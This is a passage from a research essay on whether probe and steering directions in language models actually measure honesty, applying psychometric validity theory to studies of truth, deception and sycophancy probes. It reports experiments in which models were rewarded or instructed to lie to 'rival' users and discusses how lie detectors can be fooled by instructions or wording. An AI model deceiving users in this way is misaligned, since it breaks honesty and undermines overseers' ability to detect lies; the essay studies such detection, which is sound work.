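| Meaning | Sincere mistake | Deliberate lie | Misleading truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | No | No | Yes |
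| The speaker believes the statement | Yes | No | Yes |
| The speaker says what they believe | Yes | No | Yes |
| The speaker doesn't intend to mislead | Yes | No | No |
| The speaker sounds candid | No | Yes | Yes |

A direction for truth should give the first two clerks the same low score. A direction for saying what you believe should give them different scores, and a direction for sounding candid should give the liar a higher score.

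The second and third rows of the table are identical because all three clerks are speaking. They come apart when someone only reads a statement: a clerk who sees a wrong time on a poster can disbelieve it without saying anything. This matters for language models because many probes use activations from statements that the model has only read. (A model "believes" an answer here if it gives that answer when nothing in the prompt encourages a different one.)

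### What the published contrasts fix

The next table compares five studies from earlier sections. Its last column gives the meaning that the researchers' labels follow by construction.

| Study | Contrast | Name of the direction | What the labels follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | True and false statements that the model reads | Truth | The statement is true |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own correct and incorrect answers | Truth | The answer is true |
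| Zou and colleagues | The same true statement after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | Honesty | The instruction |
| Bajwa and Poesio | The same unfinished true statement after an instruction to be honest or deceptive | Deception | The instruction |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | The model gives up or keeps its earlier answer when an expert user proposes one | Sycophantic lying | The model says what it believes, if its earlier answer shows what it believes |

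The first two rows could lead to a jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. One row concerns statements the model reads, and the other concerns its own answers. Most of the wrong answers in Azizian and colleagues' data are presumably sincere mistakes, like the first clerk's, so a probe that detects them isn't detecting lies.

Zou and colleagues and Bajwa and Poesio gave opposite names to nearly the same contrast, which could lead readers into a jangle fallacy. In both cases the statement is true on both sides of the contrast, so the labels do not track truth or belief. They track the model's intention only if the model adopts the intention that the instruction describes. The expectation-inverted prompts in the previous section also differ, because in them a true statement counts as a lie when the user expects a false one.

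No study in the table labels its examples by how candid they sound, but a direction can still capture that if honest and dishonest replies differ in style. For example, Al Zami and colleagues' persona direction mostly detected how a denial was worded.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Even labels that match the truth perfectly may match something else just as well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to study this. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to values changes every time, so a probe can't succeed by recognising a letter.

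With allies, the true value and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same. A researcher who trains a probe only on conversations with allies can label the examples by either one and will get exactly the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so for any such probe

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

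Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game well until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on rivals, so it ranked almost every pair of examples in the wrong order. By the formula, its AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994. A second probe, trained on both allies and rivals with the true values as labels, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. The name "truth probe" could therefore mislead someone into concluding that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

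As a simplified example, suppose the first number in an activation is 1 when the true value is 1 and −1 when the true value is 0, and the second number encodes the prescribed answer in the same way.

| Who asks | True value | Prescribed answer | Score on (1, 0) | Score on (1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2.5 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

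Both directions separate the ally examples perfectly, so those examples give no reason to prefer (1, 0). With rivals, (1, 0) still gives the higher score when the true value is 1, but (1, 1.5) gives the lower score. Adding rival examples labelled with the truth therefore rules out (1, 1.5).

The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1.5) are 56 degrees apart. Jayabahu measured a cosine of about 0.55, or 57 degrees, between Gemma's two probes at layer 32. If the second probe were the first with its sign reversed, the cosine would be −1. In the early layers the probes were nearly the same, with cosines of 0.95 or more, although the labels coincide for allies at every layer.

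But the angle between the two directions doesn't predict which probe will fail. In Mistral 7B they were about 54 degrees apart at the final layer, yet the probe trained on allies still scored 0.969 on rivals. That model had learned to give all rivals the same answer instead of the opposite of the truth. Aliasing makes it uncertain what a probe will follow in new situations, but the probe may still follow the right thing.

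The problem also occurs without reward training. Jayabahu told Llama-3.1-8B to lie to rivals, using differently worded instructions. For one wording, two probes both classified every held-out ally example correctly, but on the same rival examples one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Testing on more examples of the same kind as the training data would not have revealed this difference.

The second probe's perfect score is limited evidence. The probe was trained on about twice as many examples as the first, including labelled lies, which may not be available for a model that hasn't yet been caught lying. It may also just read a copy of the value stated in the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe trained on both groups was no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which counts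 against simple copying. However, the models in that version lied to rivals only some of the time, so Jayabahu couldn't reproduce the original result with a consistent liar.

Steering revealed another ambiguity in the name. At layer 24 of Gemma, a strong push along either direction made the model say that the value was 1, regardless of the actual value. Its answers to rivals therefore all became true when the value was 1 and false when it was 0. Either direction would have looked like a perfect honesty direction if it had been tested only on cases where the value was 1.

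### An instruction to lie and a lie

When the labels record which instruction the model received, as in Zou and colleagues' and Bajwa and Poesio's contrasts, their relation to lying depends on how often the model obeys. Jayabahu worked this out for an equal number of honest and deceptive instructions, counting only cases in which the deceptive instruction calls for a lie:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − share of lies under the honest instruction) + share of lies under the deceptive instruction]

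In the game, Llama lied 11.8 percent of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8 percent under the deceptive one, so the instruction label matched whether it lied in 78.5 percent of cases. When the deceptive instruction was only a hint, Gemma lied 3.8 percent of the time under it and never under the honest one, so agreement was 51.9 percent. With a stronger instruction, Gemma always obeyed and agreement was 100 percent. This is perfect aliasing again, because no example could show whether a probe was detecting the instruction or the lie.

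Jayabahu also inserted replies that didn't state a value, so none was a lie. Probes could still identify which instruction came before the reply, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when the test examples resembled the training examples and 0.66 to 0.95 when the questions and wordings were new. A probe can therefore score well at detecting "deception" on text that contains none. Zou and colleagues' honesty vector could be accurate for the same reason, since their statements were all true.

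### Deception, dishonesty and honesty as three vectors

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026), which develops a way to steer several traits at once, provides a possible jangle case. It computes mean differences for 13 traits, with separate vectors for deception, dishonesty and honesty. Each trait has five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it. The paper records activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, so these vectors also reflect how the model processes an instruction.

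Averaged over layers, the deception and dishonesty vectors had a cosine of 0.76, an angle of about 41 degrees. The honesty and dishonesty vectors had a cosine of about −0.52, so they weren't exact opposites. The dishonesty vector was about 59 degrees from the honesty vector with its sign reversed, so it was closer to the deception vector.

The choice of prompts alone could produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that deception and dishonesty are one trait with two names, or that honesty is more than the absence of dishonesty. If the prompts that discourage honesty were the ones that encourage dishonesty, and vice versa, subtraction would make the two vectors exact opposites. With any other prompts, the vectors can share a component. Suppose, for illustration, that we compare both the honest and the dishonest prompts with a neutral prompt, and the differences are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). The second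 number might be there because both prompts bring up honesty and the neutral one doesn't. The cosine is then −0.6, even though honesty and dishonesty are exact opposites in the first number.

We also can't interpret 0.76 without knowing how repeatable the vectors are. By Spearman's correction, an observed cosine of 0.76 would imply a true cosine of 0.95 if each vector had a cosine of 0.8 with a new estimate of itself, but only about 0.77 if the estimates were almost perfectly repeatable. Averaging over layers may hide further differences. Ghasemi and colleagues compared tones of voice layer by layer and found that the same two tones could be almost perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

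### Testing whether two directions measure the same thing

A high or low cosine between two directions can't show whether they capture the same trait, because that depends on how they relate to everything else, not just to each other. In Jayabahu's game, the "truth" probe and the "prescribed answer" probe trained on allies have a cosine of exactly 1, but the truth and the prescribed answer are opposites whenever a rival asks. Sadeghi and Becker's transferred sentiment vectors steered Gemma well even though their cosines with Gemma's own vector were close to zero.

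Psychologists therefore compare how two measures relate to other variables. Lawson and Robins proposed ten criteria in 2021, including whether the definitions overlap, whether the measures correlate with each other, and whether they have similar correlations with outside variables. *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline* (Blötner, 2025) adds that researchers should predict where the two measures will differ. For example, aggression is central to everyday sadism but only one of many features of psychopathy, so measures of sadism should correlate more strongly with aggression than measures of psychopathy do. But Blötner and a colleague found similar correlations, which suggested a jangle fallacy.

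To compare whole sets of correlations, Lawson and Robins recommend a statistic that depends on their size as well as their pattern. Suppose one measure correlates at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with three outside variables, and another at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The ordinary correlation between the lists is 1, although the second measure correlates much more strongly with every variable. The recommended method stacks the first list above the second in one column and the second above the first in another, then correlates the columns, which gives −0.71 here. Lawson and Robins would treat two measures as equivalent at 0.60 or above, while other researchers have used about 0.90. Blötner objects to any fixed threshold because the result depends on which outside variables are chosen. If both traits should correlate similarly with all of those variables, even different traits will look the same.

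The station clerks suggest which outside variables to choose for honesty. A researcher could score sincere mistakes, deliberate lies and misleading truths with two honesty directions, and include both blunt and friendly versions of each. If one direction scores the sincere mistake like the lie and the other doesn't, they need different names, whatever their cosine. The researcher would also have to steer with both, since directions that read a trait equally well may change it differently. (A fuller design, the multitrait-multimethod test, compares several traits and several ways of measuring them at once.)

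The useful cases for comparing the deception and dishonesty vectors are those that fit one definition but not the other. To elicit deception, Ghasemi and colleagues request misleading answers and omissions as well as falsehoods. If "dishonesty" means only saying what you don't believe, the deception vector should respond more strongly than the dishonesty vector to the third clerk. If it doesn't, one name may be enough for both, provided there were enough examples to detect a difference. In an example from Blötner, two measures correlate at 0.40 with each other, and at 0.10 and 0.20 with an outside variable. A study of 500 people would be too small to reliably detect the difference between 0.10 and 0.20, but 950 people would be enough.

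## What evidence would show that a direction measures honesty?

Even if a comparison shows that two directions measure the same thing, that thing may not be honesty. Nobody has a model's true honesty scores to check a direction against. Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety and other traits that can't be observed directly, which they call constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a test measures its construct. Psychologists disagree about what construct validity requires, so a steering direction could meet the requirements of one account but not another.

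### A network of predictions

In the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. We can use X to predict sweating without interpreting what X measures. But if someone offers the correlation as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that X might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too.

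More results would help to settle whether X measures anxiety or ambition. Suppose X also correlates at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair a student's thinking, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. Suppose it hardly correlates with social class or career goals. Ambition wouldn't explain the shock result, and a test of ambition should have correlated with career goals.

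Cronbach and Meehl call a system of such regularities a nomological network. Its laws connect constructs to one another and to things people can observe. They think the network also gives a construct its meaning, so a sketchy network leaves the construct vague. They want researchers to state their network openly, because others may have a different one in mind. If one psychologist counts only physical assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can persuade the second that a test is valid and the first that it isn't.

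A network for honesty in a language model might include these predictions:

- The score falls when the model says something it doesn't believe, but not when it is sincerely mistaken.
- It falls more often when the model has something to gain by lying.
- It doesn't depend on how long or how polite the reply is.

A direction's success in very different situations is stronger evidence that it measures honesty than repeated success in similar ones. If a direction has already succeeded on five datasets of role-played lies, success on a sixth would add little evidence.

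Separating two groups too well can also count against a measure. Cronbach and Meehl expect churchgoers to have better attitudes towards the church than other people, but would be suspicious of a test on which the two groups didn't overlap. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes separated honest from deceptive instructions perfectly, although models don't always obey such instructions. That suggests the probes were detecting the instruction rather than deception.

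When a prediction fails, the measure, the theory or the experiment may be wrong. For example, probes for ordinary truth barely detect sycophantic lies. Perhaps those probes don't measure honesty. Perhaps honesty has several unrelated parts, and the theory should distinguish them. Or perhaps the model came to believe the expert user, in which case the experiment counted sincere answers as lies. Researchers may revise the theory, according to Cronbach and Meehl, but they then need new data to test the revision.

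A direction extracted with crude labels could become a better guide to honesty than the labels themselves, but only after researchers had used it to make many successful predictions about other things. Thermometers came to be trusted in a similar way. People first judged temperature by touch, and they would have rejected a thermometer that disagreed completely with their hands. They trusted thermometers over touch once thermometers had proved more consistent and fitted a theory of heat.

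### Traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this into a procedure. They describe every test as a "trait-method unit", because its scores depend partly on the trait and partly on how the test measures it. A questionnaire score for honesty, for instance, also reflects a person's habit of agreeing with statements. To separate the two influences, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate all the scores. The resulting table is a multitrait-multimethod matrix, and it should meet four criteria:

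1. Measures of the same trait by different methods correlate substantially.
2. They correlate more highly than measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They correlate more highly than measures of different traits by the same method.
4. The traits have the same pattern of correlations with one another, whichever methods the researcher uses.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity.

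Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale, which runs from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different ones (validity). Agreement between directions from two halves of one dataset is at the reliability end. Agreement between a mean difference and a logistic-regression probe from the same pairs is only slightly closer to validity, because any quirk of the pairs affects both.

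One of the earliest such matrices, from 1934, includes honesty. Kelley and Krey had schoolchildren rate one another on eight traits and measured the same traits with a word-association test. Campbell and Fiske reprinted the results for the four most valid traits: courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. Even among these four, the two measures of honesty correlated at only 0.12. Ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with ratings of courtesy, and at 0.14 with the association test for courtesy, slightly higher than with the association test for honesty.

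Measurement noise doesn't explain the gap between these correlations. The association test for honesty had a reliability of only 0.38, but Spearman's correction for unreliability raises the 0.12 correlation only to 0.22. It raises the 0.74 correlation to 0.91, so the children hardly distinguished honest classmates from polite ones.

### An invented example with six directions

Suppose a researcher extracts directions for honesty, politeness and confidence by two methods. Method 1 compares activations after opposite instructions, such as "be honest" and "be dishonest". Method 2 compares activations on replies that people wrote to show or lack each trait, with no instructions given. The researcher then uses all six directions to score the same 1,000 texts. The numbers in both tables below are invented. Numbers in brackets are reliabilities, and numbers in bold are correlations between two measures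 of the same trait.

In the first table, the directions pass.

| | Honesty 1 | Politeness 1 | Confidence 1 | Honesty 2 | Politeness 2 | Confidence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty 1 | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Politeness 1 | 0.35 | (0.88) | | | | |
| Confidence 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | (0.91) | | | |
| Honesty 2 | **0.65** | 0.20 | 0.10 | (0.85) | | |
| Politeness 2 | 0.22 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.30 | (0.87) | |
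| Confidence 2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | **0.70** | 0.18 | 0.08 | (0.89) |

The bold numbers are all at least 0.60. The highest correlation between different traits is 0.22 across methods and 0.35 within a method. Honesty also correlates more with politeness than with confidence, whichever methods we compare.

In the second table, they fail.

| | Honesty 1 | Politeness 1 | Confidence 1 | Honesty 2 | Politeness 2 | Confidence 2 |
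|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty 1 | (0.95) | | | | | |
| Politeness 1 | 0.80 | (0.94) | | | | |
| Confidence 1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | (0.95) | | | |
| Honesty 2 | **0.25** | 0.24 | 0.26 | (0.93) | | |
| Politeness 2 | 0.28 | **0.30** | 0.22 | 0.72 | (0.92) | |
| Confidence 2 | 0.21 | 0.27 | **0.23** | 0.70 | 0.74 | (0.94) |

These directions are more reliable than the first set, and the two honesty directions agree better than chance. But honesty by method 1 correlates at 0.80 with politeness by method 1 and at only 0.25 with honesty by method 2. The bold numbers average 0.26 and the other correlations across methods average 0.25, so directions from different methods correlate hardly any better when they are meant to measure the same trait. For example, the directions from method 1 might mostly detect that the prompt contains an encouraging instruction. Something like this seems to have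 happened with the six metacognition traits mentioned earlier, whose mean differences lay mostly along one line.

A researcher who had extracted only the two honesty directions would have found a correlation of 0.25 between them across 1,000 texts. That is far above chance, so the researcher might have reported that the methods converge.

Passing the test rules out only the alternative traits included in the matrix. If the honest examples were also more cautious under both methods, the first table could look just as good even if the directions measured caution. The researcher should therefore include the traits most likely to be confused with honesty, such as caution and a candid tone, along with texts in which honesty and these traits do not occur together, like the station clerks' answers.

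Two methods also can't show how good each one is. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, recommends at least three. If the methods share nothing except the trait, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings on it, and so

share of method 1's variance due to the trait = *r*₁₂*r*₁₃/*r*₂₃

where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between methods 1 and 2, and so on. If a third honesty direction correlated at 0.52 with the first and 0.40 with the second, the trait would account for about 85 percent of the variance in the first direction's scores (0.65 × 0.52/0.40), 50 percent in the second's and 32 percent in the third's.

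Using three methods can also show that two traits are really one. Schimmack reports a study in which mothers, fathers and teachers rated children on two symptoms of attention deficit disorder, listening and being organised. Different people's ratings correlated at 0.42 on average for the same symptom and at 0.40 for different symptoms. A statistical model of these ratings put the correlation between the underlying symptoms at 0.99. Directions for deception and dishonesty could well give a similar result.

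### Must honesty exist in the model?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By this definition, which doesn't involve correlations, a direction could pass all these tests and still be invalid.

*Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (Borsboom, 2017), a thesis that predates the article but went online later, gives the reasons at length. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning would probably correlate perfectly, since both depend on the strength of the discharge and its distance, but a microphone measures only loudness. Psychological networks are also too loose to pick out a single construct. If all we know about intelligence is that it correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal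 behaviour, many other attributes fit that description.

Borsboom treats a measure as either valid or not, and its accuracy as a separate matter. A noisy direction could therefore still be valid, and perfect repeatability wouldn't make a direction valid. Cronbach and Meehl instead wanted researchers to estimate how valid a measure is.

Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that a psychological test can be valid in this causal sense only if some version of scientific realism is true. Realism is roughly the view that the unobserved things in our theories can exist. Someone who thinks "honesty" is only a convenient summary of how a model behaves can't call any direction valid in this sense, but can still ask how well the direction fits a network of predictions.

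The other, practical reply is that the definition doesn't tell anyone how to find out whether an attribute exists and causes the scores. Borsboom accepts this, and distinguishes validity, a property of a test, from validation, the research that tries to establish it. In validation, a match between predicted and observed correlations still supports the theory. *Validity*, a chapter of the professional standards for testing, describes validation as building and evaluating arguments for and against an intended interpretation of the scores. So the two camps would collect much of the same evidence.

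I find the causal view most useful for deciding which experiment to run next.

The causal view changes which experiments matter most. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute affects the scores, which is easier in a language model than in a person. A researcher could take a question the model can answer, give it a reason to lie, and compare its lie with a sincere reply in the same words. If the score differed between the two, the researcher could trace which earlier layers produced the difference and what those layers were responding to.

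| Account | What a researcher would have to show | What would count against the name "honesty" |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | Scores follow a stated theory of honesty in many kinds of situation | Sincere mistakes score like lies |
| Campbell and Fiske | Honesty directions from different methods agree better than directions for different traits from one method | All directions from one method give similar scores |
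| Borsboom and colleagues | The model has an attribute of honesty, and changes in it change the scores | Scores change with the wording while honesty stays the same |

The existence condition, that the model has an attribute for the direction to measure, may be the hardest to meet. If flattery, role-play and hiding knowledge have unrelated causes inside the model, it may have no single attribute of honesty. A direction for sycophantic lying could still be valid.

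### What steering adds

Psychologists study honesty experimentally by changing the situation, because they can't directly change a person's honesty by a known amount. Cronbach and Meehl mention experiments in which people take a test after being told to answer truthfully or to look good to an employer. But such an instruction changes people's mood, attention and guesses about the experimenter as well as their honesty. Steering adds a known vector at a known place in the model without changing the prompt or the weights, so the researcher can repeat the same question with the vector's sign reversed or with a different vector.

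However, steering tests a different causal claim from the one in Borsboom's definition. It shows whether activations along a direction affect behaviour, whereas a direction is a valid measure only if honesty affects the activations. A thermometer measures a room's temperature because heating the room makes the mercury rise, but warming the bulb with your hand doesn't heat the room. Similarly, a direction can measure honesty without steering it, which could explain why some probes detect truthfulness well but barely change it when used for steering. A direction can also steer honesty without measuring it, just as a radiator valve can change a room's temperature although its position is a poor guide to the temperature on a hot day.

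A change in behaviour is also rarely specific to one trait. To check for this, a researcher can steer with several vectors and measure several behaviours each time. Here are some invented results, in percentage points:

| Vector added | Change in honesty | Change in politeness | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +14 | +9 | +4 |
| Politeness | +11 | +12 | +4 |
| Confidence | +11 | +9 | +7 |

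The honesty vector raises honesty by 14 points, but the three vectors raise it by 12 points on average, so only 2 of the 14 points are specific to the honesty vector. The gain is therefore weaker evidence for that vector than it looks on its own. Testing random vectors of the same length would also help, since adding any large vector may make a model more cautious or more blunt.

Even a specific effect may be confined to one test. Cronbach and Meehl discuss coaching: if it raises a pupil's score on an intelligence test but doesn't improve the pupil's schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Likewise, if a vector makes a model choose more correct options on TruthfulQA but the model still lies as often in conversation, the vector has probably changed only how the model answers that sort of question.

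### Sixteen traits in fourteen models

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, compared a whole set of directions with a network of correlations from human data. The data came from 272 Taiwanese university students who answered seven questionnaires, with 114 items and 16 subscales in total. The subscales covered traits such as empathy, loneliness, life satisfaction and the Big Five, but not honesty. They correlated the subscale scores across the students, which gave one correlation for each of the 120 pairs of subscales.

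They then extracted a direction for each subscale from 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow instructions. Each prompt described a person by listing answers to all 114 items. For the loneliness direction, the answers to the loneliness items were set to the highest values in one condition and the lowest in the other, and all other answers were random. The model replied as that person to open-ended questions, such as how they spend a weekend. The direction was the mean difference in activations between the two conditions, with 200 replies in each.

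If the directions are related as the traits are in people, pairs of traits with high correlations among the students should have directions with high cosines. Hsu and colleagues tested this by correlating the cosines with the students' trait correlations across the 120 pairs. They judged significance by shuffling the order of the subscales 10,000 times, because each subscale appears in 15 pairs and the pairs therefore aren't independent.

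| Model | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.42 | 0.14 or less |
| Llama 8B | 0.37 | −0.06 |

No base model scored above 0.14, and the small instruction-tuned models also scored near zero. The 0.66 somewhat overstates the match, because the researchers chose the layer after seeing the results. At a fixed layer about 60 percent of the way through the model, the score was 0.51. Similar wording in the questionnaire items explained almost none of the match.

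The low values for base models don't show that they lack the information. When Qwen 14B Base was given a student's answers to one questionnaire and asked to predict the others, its predictions exaggerated the human correlations, with a slope of 1.28 where 1 would be a match. Probes trained on the students' real scores also recovered much of the human pattern from its activations. Perhaps base models are worse at staying in the role the prompt describes, which would weaken the contrast. In the small models, the directions were also too unreliable to support firm conclusions.

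Steering gave weaker results. Hsu and colleagues mostly used regression directions, which they fitted to predict the students' scores from the activations. They added each of the 16 directions in turn and recorded how the model's answers changed on every subscale. They then removed general shifts, as in the invented table above, and compared what was left with the human correlations. In one run with Llama 8B Instruct, the match was 0.28 (*p* = 0.009). A separate run used contrastive directions, the kind that had matched the human correlations at 0.37 in this model. The match from steering was 0.14 and not significant (*p* = 0.216), but this run used only the nine directions that were reliable enough, so it had less chance of finding an effect. Another run with Llama 8B Instruct also gave a weaker match than the first.

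So the relations among directions can roughly match those found in people even when steering with the directions shows little sign of the same structure. Hsu and colleagues call the steering exploratory and don't claim that the model uses these directions when it predicts a student's answers.

### Is human trait structure the right standard?

For directions that represent descriptions of people, the correlations between traits in humans are a sensible standard. Lonely people are usually less satisfied with life, so a model that writes as a lonely person should usually write as someone less satisfied with life. A direction named "loneliness" that lacked this relation would be suspect in the way Cronbach and Meehl describe.

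The standard has weaknesses, though. The students all answered questionnaires about themselves, which in Campbell and Fiske's terms is a single method, so any influence of that method, such as a wish to look good, affects all 120 correlations. The model's directions came from prompts made of the same questionnaires, so part of the match could come from the shared method rather than the traits. Ratings by the students' friends would provide a second method. The sample is also narrow, and students elsewhere may show different correlations.

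It's much less clear that human correlations should apply to a model's own honesty, because they describe differences between people, which needn't resemble changes within one person. Faster typists may also be more accurate, for example, but any one typist makes more mistakes when speeding up. A single model answering many prompts is more like one person than a group. To copy the design of the human studies, a researcher would need a population of models, or would have to treat different prompts or roles as different people.

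It might even be undesirable for an honesty direction to match how traits correlate in people. Suppose honest people are usually also agreeable. A direction with the same correlation would score friendly lies as more honest than blunt ones. Someone who wants to catch a model lying would prefer a direction whose scores don't depend on friendliness.

### How often researchers run these tests

Such tests are rare in related work on text embeddings. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose computational measures of abstract social concepts, such as bias, and judged how fully each paper provided several kinds of evidence.

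| Evidence | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measure is stable | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| It agrees with an independent measure of the concept | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| It is distinct from topic, style and similar influences | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| It predicts an outside outcome | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The audit is small, it could count only what the papers reported, and its judgements depend on where one draws the line between "yes" and "partly". Li and colleagues recommend that future audits use two independent raters. The pattern is still plausible, because checking stability requires only more of the same data, while the other tests require a second instrument or a rival explanation.

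Li and colleagues also tried two of their proposed tests on a measure of gratitude in short online comments. Eight versions of the measure agreed well, and each ranked a grateful comment above another comment at least 94 percent of the time. But the words and topics of the comments accounted for 78 percent of the variation in the measure's scores. Treating all of that as contamination makes the measure look worse than it is, because many grateful comments consist of little more than "Thanks", and the word itself is evidence of gratitude. The same test would be fairer for honesty, since no word reliably marks a lie. In the dataset where models deny knowing an answer, an honesty direction should have to do better than the denial alone.

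Schimmack argues that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that many papers simply declare a measure valid or cite its reliability. The limited evidence from studies that measure a trait with several methods suggests that only about 30 to 50 percent of the variance in rating scales reflects the trait they are meant to measure.

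## What extra assumptions or data would single out one direction?

To identify a single honesty direction, researchers need extra data, such as labels or specially chosen pairs of texts, or extra assumptions, such as one about how concepts vary. Causal representation learning studies which data and assumptions are enough to recover the hidden variables behind a dataset. Its guarantees vary in strength, and the weakest kind isn't enough for steering.

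### Grades of identifiability

Suppose a model represents honesty and caution linearly. Raising honesty by one unit adds a vector *a*₁ to the activation, and raising caution by one unit adds *a*₂. A method identifies these vectors up to linear mixing if it recovers the plane they span but not the vectors themselves. It might return

*b*₁ = *a*₁ + *a*₂

*b*₂ = *a*₁ − *a*₂

Adding either *b*₁ or *b*₂ makes the model more honest, but *b*₁ also makes it more cautious and *b*₂ makes it less cautious. The average of *b*₁ and *b*₂ is *a*₁, but we can't know that without knowing how the method mixed the vectors. Joshi and colleagues show that, in general, when vectors are identified only up to linear mixing, each one may change every concept. To undo the mixing, they would need pairs of texts that differ in one concept at a time.

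A stronger method identifies the vectors up to reordering and scaling. For example, it might return −3*a*₂ and 2*a*₁. Each vector changes a single concept, so we can find out which vector is which, and which way it points, with a few trials. Venkatesh and Kurapath set the same standard for a single steering vector, allowing only rescaling.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the grade of identifiability we need depends on the task. Linear mixing doesn't harm a classifier, which can recombine the scores on *b*₁ and *b*₂. For steering, separating groups of related concepts may be enough. For example, if sincerity and fairness were mixed only with each other, any vector from that group would still change only honesty.

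### Why unlabelled activations are not enough

An autoencoder is a network that turns an activation into a list of scores, then rebuilds the activation from them. As with a model's coordinates, we can mix the scores together and undo the mixing in the next step without changing the rebuilt activation. Accurate rebuilding therefore can't show that each score stands for one concept.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite proofs from 1999 and 2019 that no method can recover hidden variables from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Varimax recovers them by assuming that they are independent and have heavy-tailed distributions, and other methods rely on different assumptions.

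### Pairs that differ in one concept

The simplest addition is a pair of texts that differ only in honesty. If the model represents concepts linearly, the two activations differ by a multiple of *a*₁, so a single noiseless pair would identify the direction. The mean difference relies on this assumption.

Using paired examples fails when the pairs also differ in a second trait, because the vector then partly reflects that trait. Researchers also have to know in advance which concept they want, and writing the pairs takes a lot of work.

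### Pairs that differ in several concepts

Joshi and colleagues call their method, which looks for the explanation with the fewest concept changes per pair, a sparse shift autoencoder. Here is how it separates honesty from caution:

| Difference between the two texts | Changes needed with *a*₁ and *a*₂ | Changes needed with *b*₁ and *b*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty +3 | 1 | 2 |
| Caution +2 | 1 | 2 |
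| Honesty +1, caution +2 | 2 | 2 |

Describing the pairs takes four changes with the true vectors and six with the mixed ones, so the method selects the true ones. But if every pair changed both concepts by unrelated amounts, both descriptions would take two changes per pair, and counting changes wouldn't distinguish them. If honesty and caution always rose by equal amounts, *b*₁ alone would explain every pair, and the method would select the mixed vectors.

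The theorem requires four main conditions:

- The model represents the concepts linearly.
- No concept's vector is a weighted sum of the others, so there can't be more varying concepts than numbers in the activation.
- For every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must, between them, change all the others.
- When concepts change, the sizes of the changes vary continuously, with no fixed ratios between them.

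Under these conditions, any solution that rebuilds every difference perfectly and uses, on average, no more changes than really occurred must recover each vector up to reordering and scaling. In practice nobody knows the true number of changes, and a count is hard to optimise, so Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute values instead.

They tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. For each concept, they took the correlation with the learned score that matched it best, then averaged these correlations, so a perfect result is 1. The table compares the method with probes trained on labels and with GemmaScope, a published collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders, which work on single activations instead of differences.

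| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in two languages | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method's large advantage is on single words that the researchers chose to make two concepts correlated. On TruthfulQA, the data closest to honesty, it barely beats GemmaScope. On sycophancy and refusal, it does much worse than a probe trained with labels.

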